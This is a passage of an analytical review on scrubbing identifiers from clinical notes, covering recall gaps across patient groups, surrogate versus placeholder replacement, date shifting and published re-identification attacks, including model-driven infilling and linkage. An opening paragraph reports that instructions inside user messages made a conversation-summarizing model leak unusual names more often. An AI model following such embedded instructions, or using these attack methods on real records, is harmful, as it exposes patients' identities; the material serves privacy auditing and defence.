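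Chat logs pose another problem because users' messages contain instructions that a language model may follow. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* by giving simulated conversations to Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing conversations without personal details. When the user had asked the chatbot to keep an unusual name intact, the share of summaries that revealed the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The request made no difference for common names. A company that scrubs chat logs with a language model should therefore calculate the leak rate separately for messages containing such instructions.

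### Differences between groups of patients

Several studies have found that recall depends on the ethnic origin of names. Xiao and colleagues took 100 discharge records from a Massachusetts hospital group and filled in names mainly used by white, Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans. The surrounding text was the same, so any difference in recall came from the names. Across 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions, most of the nine tools showed statistically significant gaps. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all did better on white and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. On average, the tools found even very rare white names more often than moderately common Asian names.

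NeuroNER, a tagger trained on i2b2 notes, found 94% of names overall, but its recall for the four groups differed from its average by a mean of 4.5 percentage points. For flair, a general-purpose tagger with 97% recall, the mean difference was only 0.6 points. Philter had no measurable racial gap, but it found only 79% of the names.

Names that are also English words were the hardest to detect. The two names with the lowest recall both had the first name "An". But double meanings do not fully explain the gaps between groups, which remained when Xiao and colleagues used only names with a second meaning. The training data seem to matter more. When the researchers trained NeuroNER further on clinical notes filled with names from all the groups, its recall rose from 95% to 98% and the racial gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. When they used only the most popular names, recall fell to 87% and the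 gap grew to 6.5 points. The tools are from 2023 or earlier, but Zambare and colleagues' 2026 comparison found a similar weakness in BERT, though not in the largest Llama model.

Newer language models can also fail to recognize unusual names. Pham and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put each name in short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. GPT-5-mini recognized 86% of these names and 99.6% of common American first names, while GPT-5 recognized 72% and 97%. Recall in ordinary notes should be higher, because the test is deliberately hard, and human volunteers classified only about two-thirds of a difficult selection correctly. The test does not sort names by ethnic origin, but it shows that people with rare names can get less protection than people with common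 names like Emily or Jacob.

Most of the models also recognized some names in one passage and missed them in another. This lowers all-or-nothing recall, since a single missed mention is enough for a leak. Repeated mentions also widen small differences in recall between groups. If each note mentions the patient's name three times and misses are independent, a recall of 99% leaves the name in 3% of notes, while a recall of 95% leaves it in 14%.

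Samples are usually too small to reveal differences in leak rate between groups of patients. At Providence, scrubbing left identifiers in 33% of the notes from Asian patients that had contained them, compared with 17% for white patients. But the sample had only 42 notes from Asian patients. If about 30 of them contained identifiers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Mico and Taiyab say they need a larger sample to test the difference.

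A simple random sample would need almost 4,900 notes to include 299 from a group of that size. Sampling extra notes from small groups reduces the total needed, as it does for rare types of note. For names, a hospital can also follow Xiao and colleagues and insert names from each group into its own notes. This provides enough cases for every group but won't show differences in how staff write about real patients.

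Some groups may be missing from a test. Lukmanjaya and colleagues excluded reports about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children because they thought such work should be designed with Indigenous researchers. Their 92% recall for names therefore does not measure how well the tool would protect those children.

Separate results also require larger samples because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. A hospital that reports 20 bounds at 95% confidence should expect about one to be too optimistic if the scrubber is exactly at the limit in every category. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, each category needs 597 identifiers without a miss instead of 299. Few hospitals could do this for every combination of identifier, note type and patient group. They can still set a required recall for each identifier type, each note type and each group separately, and withhold any part of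 the batch whose sample is too small to support it.

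## Replacing identifiers with labels or realistic substitutes

The leak rate measures how many identifiers remain in the text, but how easily a reader can spot them depends on what the scrubber put in place of the ones it removed. If the scrubber used placeholders, line 6 of Marian Kowalczyk's note reads "kowalcyzk prefers calls before 8, on [PHONE]", and the only name in the note is obviously real. If it used surrogates, the note might begin "Seen 2 May 2025: Susan Miller" and end "kowalcyzk prefers calls before 8, on 802-555-0178". A reader can no longer assume that a name is genuine, although two surnames for one patient may look suspicious.

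### Hiding missed identifiers among invented ones

Researchers call this use of surrogates "hiding in plain sight". *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends it because it gives the hospital plausible deniability about any single record.

In 2020, Carrell and colleagues tested whether readers could find real identifiers left among surrogates. They used 2,000 clinical documents from each of two healthcare settings to produce two sets of 100, in which surrogates replaced the identifiers that a typical trained tagger had found. Two readers from the originating institution and two outsiders then searched for the identifiers that the tagger had missed. On average, a reader found 27% of them, with insiders finding 32% and outsiders 22%. Readers found 45% of the missed organization names but only 23% of the patient names and 9% of the ages.

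The 70% figure overstates the protection. When readers marked a patient's name as real, they were right 57% of the time, which leaves little room to deny that a marked name is real. These figures are averages for single readers, and a group would probably find more. The detection rate was more than double that of earlier studies with human readers, which implies those readers found at most about 13%.

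Attackers who used machine learning did much better. In a 2019 experiment, Carrell and colleagues played an attacker who had obtained 800 scrubbed outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a tagger on those marks and ran it on the other half. The new tagger tended to miss the same things as the health system's tagger, so any identifier it missed was probably a leak. This "parrot attack" exposed 211 of 310 leaks (68%) and wrongly flagged 191 surrogates as leaks. Marking 400 notes by hand takes time, but a language model could now do much of that work.

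Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, report that human readers found a smaller share of leaks than Carrell's readers did. Five native Dutch speakers searched 100 reports containing 21 recognizable leaks and 1,039 surrogates. The best reader found three leaks, and all five together found five. Each reader made between 24 and 55 wrong marks. Builtjes and colleagues conclude that the readers did no better than chance, but 21 leaks are too few to rule out some skill. The 95% interval for the share of leaks the best reader found is 3% to 36%, which includes the 27% that Carrell's readers averaged.

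None of these attackers knew whose records they were looking for. Someone who does can search for the surname, and surrogates will hide a leaked surname only if it is also common among the invented ones. The risk formula of Scaiano and colleagues allows a discount for leaks that attackers cannot recognize. A hospital that discounts its leak rate by 70% assumes that the attacker has no software and no particular patient in mind.

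### Why surrogate quality matters

Surrogates hide leaks only if they resemble real identifiers. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, examined a service sold by their employer, Custodian Labs. Two of them judged 197 of its surrogates and agreed that 23% were defective. Some contradicted the rest of the document, and others were strings such as "nxxxxx0". They also found that detectors recognized names and numbers from Faker, a free library of invented values, slightly more often than real ones. An attacker can download such a library, and a name missing from it is more likely to be real.

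Most tools replace a name with the same surrogate throughout a document. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that this consistency makes a missed mention stand out. If a note names the patient six times and the tool misses one, the surrogate "Susan Miller" appears five times and the real name "Kowalczyk" appears once.

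Osborne and colleagues' alternative is to keep the previous surrogate half the time and draw a new one otherwise, so that a real name the scrubber misses is one of several. They simulated this on 3,617 documents from 165 patients in Alabama, assuming that the scrubber missed 0.1% of the most sensitive identifiers. The share of documents with an exposed leak fell from 27.1% to 0.1%. However, the simulation assumes that attackers cannot identify a leaked value if it appears no more often than the most repeated surrogate, and Osborne and colleagues did not test this on any attackers. The method also gives one patient several names in the same note.

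### Three versions of the same documents

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared surrogates and placeholders directly in *The Text Beside the Image*. They ran 15 detectors, eight of them language models, over four collections and made three versions of each collection: the original, one with surrogates and one with placeholders. Both scrubbed versions replaced the same spans, so any difference between them comes from the form of replacement. The surrogates were chosen by a keyed one-way function, which gives a name the same surrogate everywhere and which nobody can recompute without the secret key.

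The team recommends a union of 13 detectors, leaving out two language models that were ten to a hundred times slower and did not improve detection. The table shows the union's sensitivity (recall) for mentions of people and its specificity, the share of ordinary words it left unchanged.

| Collection | Documents | Sensitivity for people | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIO:DE, German discharge letters | 400 | 99.98% | 86.86% |
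| TAB, English court judgments | 1,268 | 99.58% | 85.04% |
| OntoNotes, news and other genres in English, Chinese and Arabic | 5,994 | 93.52% | 93.18% |
| Enron, English e-mails | 58,636 | 99.06% | 62.35% |

In the German letters, the union missed one of 2,800 mentions of people, but 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some type. The union also replaced 13% of the ordinary words in the letters and 38% in the e-mails, while Burkin's recall-first stack removed less than 1% of the harmless text in the nursing notes. The letters were an easier test than a hospital's raw notes because they had already been de-identified, and Maier and colleagues had inserted new names. The researchers deliberately left dates unchanged and did not score them, although dates made up 85% of the marked words.

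In OntoNotes, sensitivity for all the replaced types was 98.9% in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic. For people alone, the gap was smaller, at 99.1%, 93.2% and 87.8%. The Arabic texts were only 7% of the documents but contained 45% of the identifying words. The results look worse when counted by document, with 790 of the 5,994 OntoNotes documents and 47 of the 1,268 judgments still containing a name.

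### Attacks on the surrogates

If a name gets the same surrogate throughout a collection, an attacker can try to guess the name from how often the surrogate appears. In a German collection, for example, the most frequent surrogate surname might stand for Müller. Maier and colleagues tried this attack with a public list of name frequencies, but matching by frequency recovered no identities in any collection. The only names it got right were ones that the detectors had missed and left in clear text. Even with the collection's own name frequencies, which a real attacker would not have, the attack matched at most one identity per collection.

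A second attack compared the words around people's names. The attacker already knows who appears in some documents and looks for similar wording in the others. In the original e-mails, this picked the right person out of 3,697 candidates 71.98% of the time. With surrogates, the figure fell to 0.93%, or 3.94% for an attacker who first trained a model on labeled examples of other people. The trained attacker's rate is low, but it is 146 times the rate expected from guessing.

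On the discharge letters, the untrained attack linked nobody and the trained one was right in about one of 138 attempts (0.71%). This is weak evidence of safety because the attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time even on the original letters. More than half of the people appeared in just one letter, so they had no second letter to link. Neither attack was possible on the judgments or OntoNotes, which do not record whether the same person appears in different documents.

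The team then changed how the detectors combined on the e-mails:

| Rule for replacing a span | Sensitivity for people | Correct links, untrained attack | Names left in clear text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector marks it | 99.06% | 0.93% | 152 |
| At least two detectors agree | 83.10% | 5.09% | 1,816 |
| All detectors agree | 4.43% | 25.51% | Not reported |

Lower sensitivity meant more linkage in every configuration tested. Colleagues' names left in an e-mail help the attacker identify who wrote or received it. In a newsletter post with the same title as the preprint, *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) advises readers to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement".

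The advice is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of missed names. Requiring agreement also leaves more ordinary words in the text, and the attack compares words. Some of the union's protection on the e-mails may come from the 38% of ordinary words it replaced, so a more precise scrubber with equally high recall might allow more linkage than 0.93%.

In a third attack, a language model tried to pick the person behind each replaced name from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the court judgments, the model was right 11% of the time with surrogates and 34% with placeholders. On OntoNotes, it was right 29% of the time with surrogates and 63% with placeholders. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized these widely available texts and that the invented names misled it. On the German letters, which are not freely available, its accuracy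 was close to chance with both.

An attacker can easily remove this advantage of surrogates by replacing each one with [PERSON], which restores the placeholder version exactly, as the team confirmed on both public collections. Surrogates therefore help hide names the scrubber missed but add little protection for names it has already replaced.

### What each form preserves

Surrogates keep sentences looking natural, which helps software that works word by word. A name-recognition program was run on the discharge letters before and after replacement, and its two outputs agreed with a score of 0.611 (out of 1) for surrogates and 0.004 for placeholders. The placeholder score is so low mostly because the program never treats [PERSON] as a name. Placeholders did better when a program classified whole sections of a letter. Its score was 0.749 on the original text and fell by 0.038 with placeholders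 and 0.072 with surrogates. Perhaps a neutral label is less misleading than an invented name, but the experiment doesn't show why placeholders did better.

The number of wrong removals mattered more than the form of replacement. When the team replaced only spans marked by at least 8 of the 15 detectors, rather than every span marked by at least one, the name-recognition score with surrogates rose from 0.478 to 0.898 on the judgments and from 0.330 to 0.754 on the e-mails. The score for extracting drug names from the letters fell by 0.02 when the team replaced every marked span and showed no clear change under the 8-detector rule. But the extraction program scored only 0.371 on the original letters, so it may have been too inaccurate to reveal much damage.

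Wrong removals are also harder to notice with surrogates. Readers can see that something is missing from "[NAME] catheter", but "Hansen catheter" looks like a real device. Builtjes and colleagues found such errors in only about one report in twelve, which many projects could tolerate. With surrogates, the 13-detector union would insert false words throughout a letter, so placeholders seem safer for a detector that removes so much.

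*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) gives two arguments against placeholders in training data. Taggers trained on text full of [PERSON] labels do poorly on ordinary text, and the labels distort measures of how well a language model predicts a document. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinical models are commonly trained on redacted text, but few researchers have studied how this affects them.

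Some tasks hardly depend on the identifiers. Bao and colleagues asked three small language models which broad groups of diagnoses applied to Spanish case reports. Replacing the identifiers with the commercial surrogates, Faker surrogates or asterisks changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But accuracy at identifying the patient's age group fell by 14 to 23 points with Faker, which draws ages at random, and by 5 to 7 points with asterisks.

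An older program in Osborne's tests apparently mistook "ER" for the estrogen receptor, a marker used in breast cancer, after "UAB ER", an emergency room, became "ACH ER". A newer model trained for its task performed about equally well with placeholders and every kind of surrogate.

### Inconsistent identities

A scrubber that chooses each surrogate separately can make one person look like several, or several look like one. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "Jon Smith" becomes "Morgan Blake" while "J Smith", the same doctor, becomes "B Cooper". A researcher studying whether patients do better with one regular doctor would wrongly count two doctors. The team, at Oracle Health, built a system that links mentions of the same person before replacing them, which raised their score for consistent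 identities from 62.1% to 92.5%.

A keyed function prevents only some of these errors because its output depends on how a name is spelled. Maier's system gives "Dr. Weber" and "weber" the same surrogate, but gives "Weber" and "Kay Weber" different ones. It also gives two unrelated people called Weber the same surrogate. In the e-mails, 37.7% of people had surrogates that changed between documents, compared with 5.0% in the letters, where the inserted names varied less. Stricter matching of names would reduce these changes but give more people the same surrogate. A hospital can avoid much of the problem for patients by using the record number to link their names before replacing them, but relatives and outside doctors often have no record number.

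### Shifted dates

Replacement dates must also be consistent. If the scrubber changes each date independently, the record may show a patient leaving the hospital before arriving. In Das's example, a patient's birth year is changed from 1973 to 1980, but the note still mentions a 50th birthday before a visit in September 2023, when the new birth year would make the patient 43.

The usual solution is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. For SHIELD, Posada and colleagues shift them by 3 to 90 days, using a secret key to calculate the number from the patient's identifier. The intervals between events stay the same, so researchers can still measure how long a treatment took to work.

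Even when Hellemans and colleagues gave their date-and-age module the correct location of every date and age, it failed on 0.8% of them in hospital notes and 3.0% in general practice notes, mostly because of unusual formats. When the module relied on the scrubber's detections, the failure rates were 3.4% and 6.0%. Their software doesn't assign an exact day to a vague date. With a shift of ten days, for example, it changes "May 2023" to "May/June 2023".

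Preserving the intervals between dates may also help an attacker recognize a patient. *De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* (2022) notes that a uniform shift leaves the sequence of intervals unchanged. Someone who knows that a neighbor had an operation, returned to the hospital 11 days later and returned again after another 40 could search for those gaps. Weekdays can help an attacker work out the shift itself. If a clinic that opens only on Tuesdays appears to see a patient on Fridays, the shift must be three days plus a whole number of weeks. If shifts range from 3 to 90 days in a known direction, that reduces 88 possibilities to 13.

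These risks may be small in a large collection. According to Hellemans and colleagues, the outside auditors of San Francisco's scrubbed notes estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. That would still be up to about 690 of the 2.75 million patients in the collection.

When a scrubber shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, missing one date can expose the rest. Suppose it moves Marian Kowalczyk's visit from 14 March to 2 May 2025 but misses "seen 14 March" in a follow-up letter. Anyone who recognizes that both dates refer to the same visit can recover the other original dates in her notes by subtracting 49 days from each shifted one.

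## Testing scrubbed patient records with re-identification attacks

Even a perfect scrubber would leave Marian Kowalczyk's occupation, triplets and rare disease in her notes, and every added fact shrinks the group of people who fit them all. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (2026) measures how fast this happens. The researchers disclosed facts about simulated patients one at a time, as a doctor might over several messages to a chatbot, and tracked how many records in a synthetic hospital database still matched. None of the facts was a direct identifier. By the end, 79.9% of the patients had fewer than five matching records. Reaching that point took a median of seven facts, or four when the rarest facts came first.

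An attacker who finds four records that match a scrubbed note still doesn't know which patient it describes. The most direct way to find out how often an attacker can identify the patient is to try it on scrubbed notes whose patients the tester already knows.

### Setting up a test

The tester has to decide what the attacker knows. A neighbor of Marian's would know about the triplets but perhaps not the disease, while her insurer would know the disease and the date of the operation but perhaps not about the triplets. One of them could recognize her in a scrubbed note even if the other couldn't.

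The attacker also needs a list of candidates, because a program can match a note only to people it has a record of. The list might be a register of vets, a voter roll or the hospital's own patient index. If the patient is not on the list, the attack fails however revealing the note is. If the list contains only the patients whose notes are in the test, the attack is easier than it would be in practice. An attacker may be unable to bring a list into a secure environment of the kind Ford and colleagues describe.

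Success can mean that the attacker's first guess is right, or only that the right person is somewhere in the top ten. The difference is large on a short list. With 85 candidates, random guessing puts the right person first 1.2% of the time and in the top ten 12% of the time. Any success rate should therefore be reported with this chance baseline.

### DIRI

DIRI (De-Identification/Re-Identification), from 2024, was an early test of this kind on real notes. The researchers took notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and scrubbed them with the rule-based tool Philter and with two trained taggers. They then used a language model to try to match each scrubbed note to a patient. ClinicalBERT, the best scrubber, masked all the identifiers known to the researchers, but the attack still matched 9% of the notes it scrubbed to the right patient.

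Two features of the test helped the attacker. The researchers selected notes with plenty of header data, and headers tend to repeat facts from the patient's record. A short progress note would give a matching program fewer facts to use. The attacker had also trained on notes already matched to their records, which a hospital employee might be able to obtain but a stranger probably could not. The 9% figure is therefore likely too high for a stranger with an ordinary set of notes, at least with 2024 models. A well-equipped attacker is still a sensible choice for a hospital testing its own scrubber, since a scrubber that withstands it should also withstand weaker ones.

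### The New York University study

In their February 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues split the attack into two steps, first inferring facts about the patient and then using those facts to search a list. They collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, and scrubbed them with Philter. They then trained BERT to predict six attributes from the scrubbed text:

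- the patient's sex
- the borough where the patient lived (five boroughs, or "others")
- the year of the note
- the month of the note
- whether the patient's home area was above or below the median income
- whether the patient had public or private insurance

The model did better than chance on all six with as few as 1,000 training notes.

In the second step, the attacker keeps everyone on the list who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random. The attacker can also hedge, for instance by keeping the two likeliest boroughs instead of one. This makes it more likely that the group includes the patient, but it also leaves more people to choose from. The probability of success is

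P(group contains the patient) × 1 ÷ (number of people in the group)

To use invented numbers, if the group contained the patient 17% of the time and had 50 members, the attacker would pick the right person 0.17 × 1/50 = 0.34% of the time. Jiang and colleagues tried every degree of hedging for all six attributes, and the highest probability they found was also 0.34%. Always guessing the most common values gave 0.0091% at best, about 37 times lower. They calculate the chance that the group contains the patient by multiplying the success rates for the six attributes, which is exact only if the errors are unrelated.

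The attacker was probably searching among the roughly 17,000 patients in the test portion, not all 170,283. A random pick from the test portion would be right 0.006% of the time, which is close to the 0.0091% baseline, while a random pick from all the patients would be right only 0.0006% of the time. With about 17,000 patients, a 0.34% success rate would mean about 58 correct picks.

The attack assumes that the list includes every patient, with correct values for all six attributes. Jiang and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that a partial list would make the attack harder. They mention voter rolls as a possible source for real attackers, but voter rolls contain only some of the attributes. They list names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not insurance type or the month of a hospital visit. An insurer or a hospital employee might have all six. To train the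 model, the attacker also needs thousands of scrubbed notes with known answers, ideally from the same hospital.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call 0.34% a conservative lower bound, because a real attacker would not pick from the group at random. Someone who had narrowed Marian's note down to 50 people would look for the one with triplets. This argument is convincing if the attacker already has the list and the training notes. For anyone else, the probability could be lower.

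Their extrapolation to the whole country is much weaker. They apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban U.S. residents and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. But a list of 278 million is more than a thousand times longer than the study's, so about a thousand times as many people would match any six attributes, and the attacker's chance of picking the right one would shrink accordingly. The expected number of correct picks would stay roughly the same, in the dozens or hundreds.

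### What predicting a borough can show

Jiang and colleagues also conclude more broadly that the "vast majority" of re-identification risk comes from content outside the listed identifiers. They base this on how well a model could predict the patient's borough from three versions of a note. They report AUC, the percent chance that the model scores a borough higher for a random patient who lives there than for one who does not. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

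| Text the model received | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

Scrubbing lowered the AUC by only 4.43 points. If an AUC of 50 represents guessing, the scrubbed notes kept 86% of the original notes' advantage over guessing. This is good evidence that removing identifiers does little to hide where a patient lives.

The 4.43-point difference in AUC measures how much the removed items helped predict a patient's borough. It is poor evidence about identity, because a borough of New York has hundreds of thousands of residents or more. A medical record number identifies one patient and may reveal nothing about the borough, so removing it could eliminate the easiest way to identify the patient without changing the AUC at all. To support the broader claim, the researchers would also have to run the whole attack on the original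 notes, where a name alone would often identify the patient.

The scrubbed notes may also have contained some identifiers, since Philter misses some. The hospital system has three locations, so a leftover clinic or street name could point to a borough. Without a count of the missed identifiers, nobody can tell how much of the 78.35 came from content that Safe Harbor permits. The diagnosis-only result avoids most of this problem, but 58.57 is not far above guessing.

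### Why 9% and 0.34% are not comparable

The two percentages measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the New York University notes were about 26 times safer than the Weill Cornell notes. DIRI's 9% is the share of notes that the attack matched correctly, using whatever clues remained in the text. The 0.34% is a calculated probability for an attacker who reduces each note to six attributes, most of them very coarse, and then draws at random. The studies also used different kinds of notes, as one selected notes with rich headers from patients with a single condition and the other used a general hospital population.

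The difference in list length alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose an attack always narrows the candidates to the best-fitting 1%, and the patient is always among them. On a list of 1,000 people, this leaves 10 candidates, so a random pick from them is right 10% of the time. On a list of 100,000, it leaves 1,000, and a random pick is right 0.1% of the time. The difference in scrubbers doesn't explain the gap, because the New York University team used Philter, which did worse than ClinicalBERT in the DIRI test, yet its notes have the lower figure.

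### A commissioned attack on a published trial report

Both of these attacks had a ready-made list. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could identify patients without one. Drug companies seeking approval submit reports that include narratives about individual patients. After the companies anonymize these reports, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada publish them. Both regulators accept a re-identification probability of up to 0.09 per patient.

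The report described a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop, in people with diabetes who were having cataract surgery. Privacy Analytics anonymized the report using the risk framework of Scaiano and colleagues, which combines the scrubber's recall with an estimate of how many people share each patient's characteristics. Where the upper confidence limit of the risk exceeded 0.09, the team generalized or deleted quasi-identifiers until the limit was 0.09 or lower. This gave patients more protection than scrubbing under Safe Harbor does.

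A separate company, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 American participants. Its analysts searched social media, death records, voter rolls and hospital discharge data, filed freedom of information requests and considered recruiting the same patients again. They spent 145 hours on the attack, not counting project management, and found six suspected matches, or one for every 24.2 hours. Two came from posts on Facebook and Reddit and four from death records on Ancestry.com.

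The analysts had little confidence in any of the six suspected matches. On a five-point scale, they gave four the lowest score, meaning less than 20% confidence, and two the next lowest, meaning 20% to 39%. If those scores are accurate, we would expect one or two correct matches at most. Nobody checked, because the manufacturer does not know the participants' names and would have had to ask each trial site. Checks in earlier studies suggest that most suspected matches are wrong. Branson and colleagues cite a test on 15,000 hospital admission records de-identified under Safe Harbor, in which attackers suspected 20 matches and 2 were correct. In another test, which used news stories to find patients in Washington State's hospital data, 8 of 35 suspected matches were correct.

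Branson and colleagues conclude that the guidance can protect patients adequately. That seems fair for this report, but the average risk understates the risk to patients who died. Only five participants in the trial died, and the analysts found suspected matches for four patients through death records. Even if all four matches were wrong, the search had still narrowed to individual candidates for most of the patients who had died, because a date of death is public and few people share it.

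The test also favored the anonymization, because diabetes and cataracts are common and a skilled team did the work. Only 10% of the dossiers that the EMA had published by 2018 used a quantitative method like this one, while 61% relied on qualitative judgements of risk. The analysts bought no commercial data and obeyed the law, whereas criminals might break it. Several of the paper's authors worked for Novartis, a division of which sponsored the trial, or for the companies that did the anonymization and the attack. The figure of 24 hours per suspected match dates from 2020, when people had to do the searching themselves.

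### Guessing the masked text

An attacker can also try to reverse the scrubbing by guessing what each placeholder replaced. Charpentier and Lison (2025) automated this in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*. Their program searches a collection of background documents for the 100 most similar to the scrubbed text. For each placeholder, it selects the most useful passages from those documents, and a language model uses them to propose the missing words. The program inserts each guess before moving on to the next placeholder, so each guess can make later ones better or worse, depending on whether it is correct.

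The test used 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients, with four levels of background knowledge. Another model then ranked the 85 names by how well each fitted the filled-in note. The table shows the results for the better of the two guessing models.

| Attacker's background documents | Masked items recovered exactly | Right patient in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 62.4% |
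| Structured records of 1,146 patients, including these 85 | 18.9% | 62.1% |
| The same, plus all the other original notes | 42.3% | 77.9% |
| The same, plus the original of the note under attack | 90.9% | 98.7% |

The attacker in the 90.9% result already has the unscrubbed note and so has little left to learn, which makes the result more useful as a check that the program works. The third row is closer to a real danger. Most patients in such a collection have several notes, so this attacker may have an unscrubbed letter about the same patient and can copy the name and dates from it. A specialist who received one referral letter could be in that position.

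In the second row, records of the very patients in the notes added almost nothing. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the program had trouble finding the relevant facts because of how those records were formatted. A better program might recover much more from the same data.

In the right-hand column's baseline, with all the placeholders still in place, the ranking model put the correct patient in the top ten 57.0% of the time, against 12% by chance. Filling in the placeholders without background documents added only about five percentage points. Most of the model's success therefore came from text that the scrubber had left alone. This fits the examples of the vet and the dressage rider, but the notes are synthetic, and Charpentier and Lison warn that the generation process may have left clues that real notes would not contain.

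On 127 real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the same program recovered less than 1% of the masked items without background documents and 11.3% with general legal material. Their follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), used two versions of a newer model, Qwen3 4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. It also filled in the placeholders in several orders and combined the guesses in a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The table shows the share of masked items that this vote recovered exactly.

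| Model and background knowledge | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, general knowledge | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, general knowledge | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| Direct answers, original judgments included | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Reasoning, original judgments included | 81.5% | 55.2% |

Reasoning helped mainly when the answer was somewhere in the attacker's documents, and it took about 25 times as long. When the attacker didn't have the originals, more than nine out of ten names and other direct identifiers stayed hidden. That is encouraging, especially since the "general" material included made-up news articles and blog posts that another model had written from the original judgments. The judgments are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. However, the largest model Charpentier and Lison tested, Qwen3 4B, is very small by current standards.

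Each quasi-identifier that the program did recover would add only one more fact to a search. The method is probably most useful for checking text before it leaves the hospital, to find placeholders whose surrounding words reveal something about what was removed, as "the German city of [PLACE]" reveals the country.

### From an attack to a set of candidates

Each test so far measures one attack's success rate on one batch of documents but provides no estimate for the next document. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to provide one by turning an attack's ranking into a set of candidates that contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

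The tester first runs the attack on calibration documents, whose subjects are known. The attack must give every candidate a probability. A candidate's score is their own probability plus the probabilities of everyone else ranked at least as high. If the attack gives Ana 0.50, Beth 0.30, Carla 0.15 and Dina 0.05, their scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. For each calibration document, the tester records only the true subject's score, which is lower the higher the attack ranked that person.

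The tester then sorts the recorded scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration documents and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 100 documents and 95% confidence, that is the 96th smallest score. For a new document, the set contains every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.90 would put Ana and Beth in the set.

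The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new document is of the same kind as the 100 calibration documents, its true subject's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 96 is 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds however good or bad the attack is, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. A hospital could apply the method to its own notes, since it knows which patient each one describes.

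Huang and colleagues tested the method on court judgments, biographies, blog posts and short descriptions of people, but not on clinical notes. The set included the true subject about as often as intended. The table shows some of the results at 95% confidence.

| Documents and attacker's information | Candidates | First guess right | Median size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments, basic case data | 1,268 | 5.2% | 1,268 |
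| Court judgments, keywords | 1,268 | 97.3% | 1 |
| Judgments with quasi-identifiers masked, keywords | 1,268 | 87.2% | 4 |
| Biographies, profiles of each person | 1,000 | 36.2% | 264 |
| Biographies, with clues extracted by a Llama model | 1,000 | 42.0% | 189 |
| Descriptions of famous people | about 400 | 47.0% | 120 |

The size of the set depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and also on the chosen confidence level. In the first two rows, the set was usually the entire list with basic case data and a single case with keywords. When the same attack was run on the same judgments with masked quasi-identifiers, the median set had 19 members at 99% confidence, 4 at 95% and 1 at 90%.

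The biographies show a more serious problem with using set size to measure safety. The attacker's first guess was right for more than a third of them, even though the median set held 264 candidates. The sets are large because they have to include the true subject in nearly all cases, even those where the attack ranked that person far down the list. Huang and colleagues suggest that a data holder could withhold documents whose sets are too small. With a minimum of 20 candidates, that rule would release at least half of these biographies, and the attacker's first guess could be right for many of them. A hospital should therefore report how often the first guess is right alongside the size of the set.

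The 95% coverage is also an average over all documents. A hospital could meet it with 97% coverage for patients with common conditions and 60% for a small group with rare ones. Calibrating separately for each group would fix this, but it requires enough notes from each group.

The guarantee no longer holds if the documents or the attack change. When Huang and colleagues calibrated an attack using ten known posts per blogger and then gave it only one, the set contained the right blogger 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. The guarantee also does not cover people who are missing from the list. In one test on descriptions of fictional people, the attack kept only the 50 most likely candidates to save time. The right one was missing in 16% of cases, so coverage fell to 84%. If the right person is missing with probability ρ, the method guarantees coverage of only (1 − ρ)(1 − α). A hospital cannot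 calculate this figure without knowing how complete an outsider's list would be.

The main limitation of the guarantee is that it covers only the attack the tester ran. A better attack could produce a much smaller set from the same note. The experiments give little indication of how much smaller, because most of the attacks simply compared words. Huang and colleagues tried clues from GPT-5 on two groups of descriptions, but the published figures are all identical to those without clues, so the clues may never have reached the search. A hospital can recalibrate for each new attack it thinks of, but an attacker who searches the open web does not start from a fixed list of candidates.

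## Testing scrubbed text against web search and attribute inference

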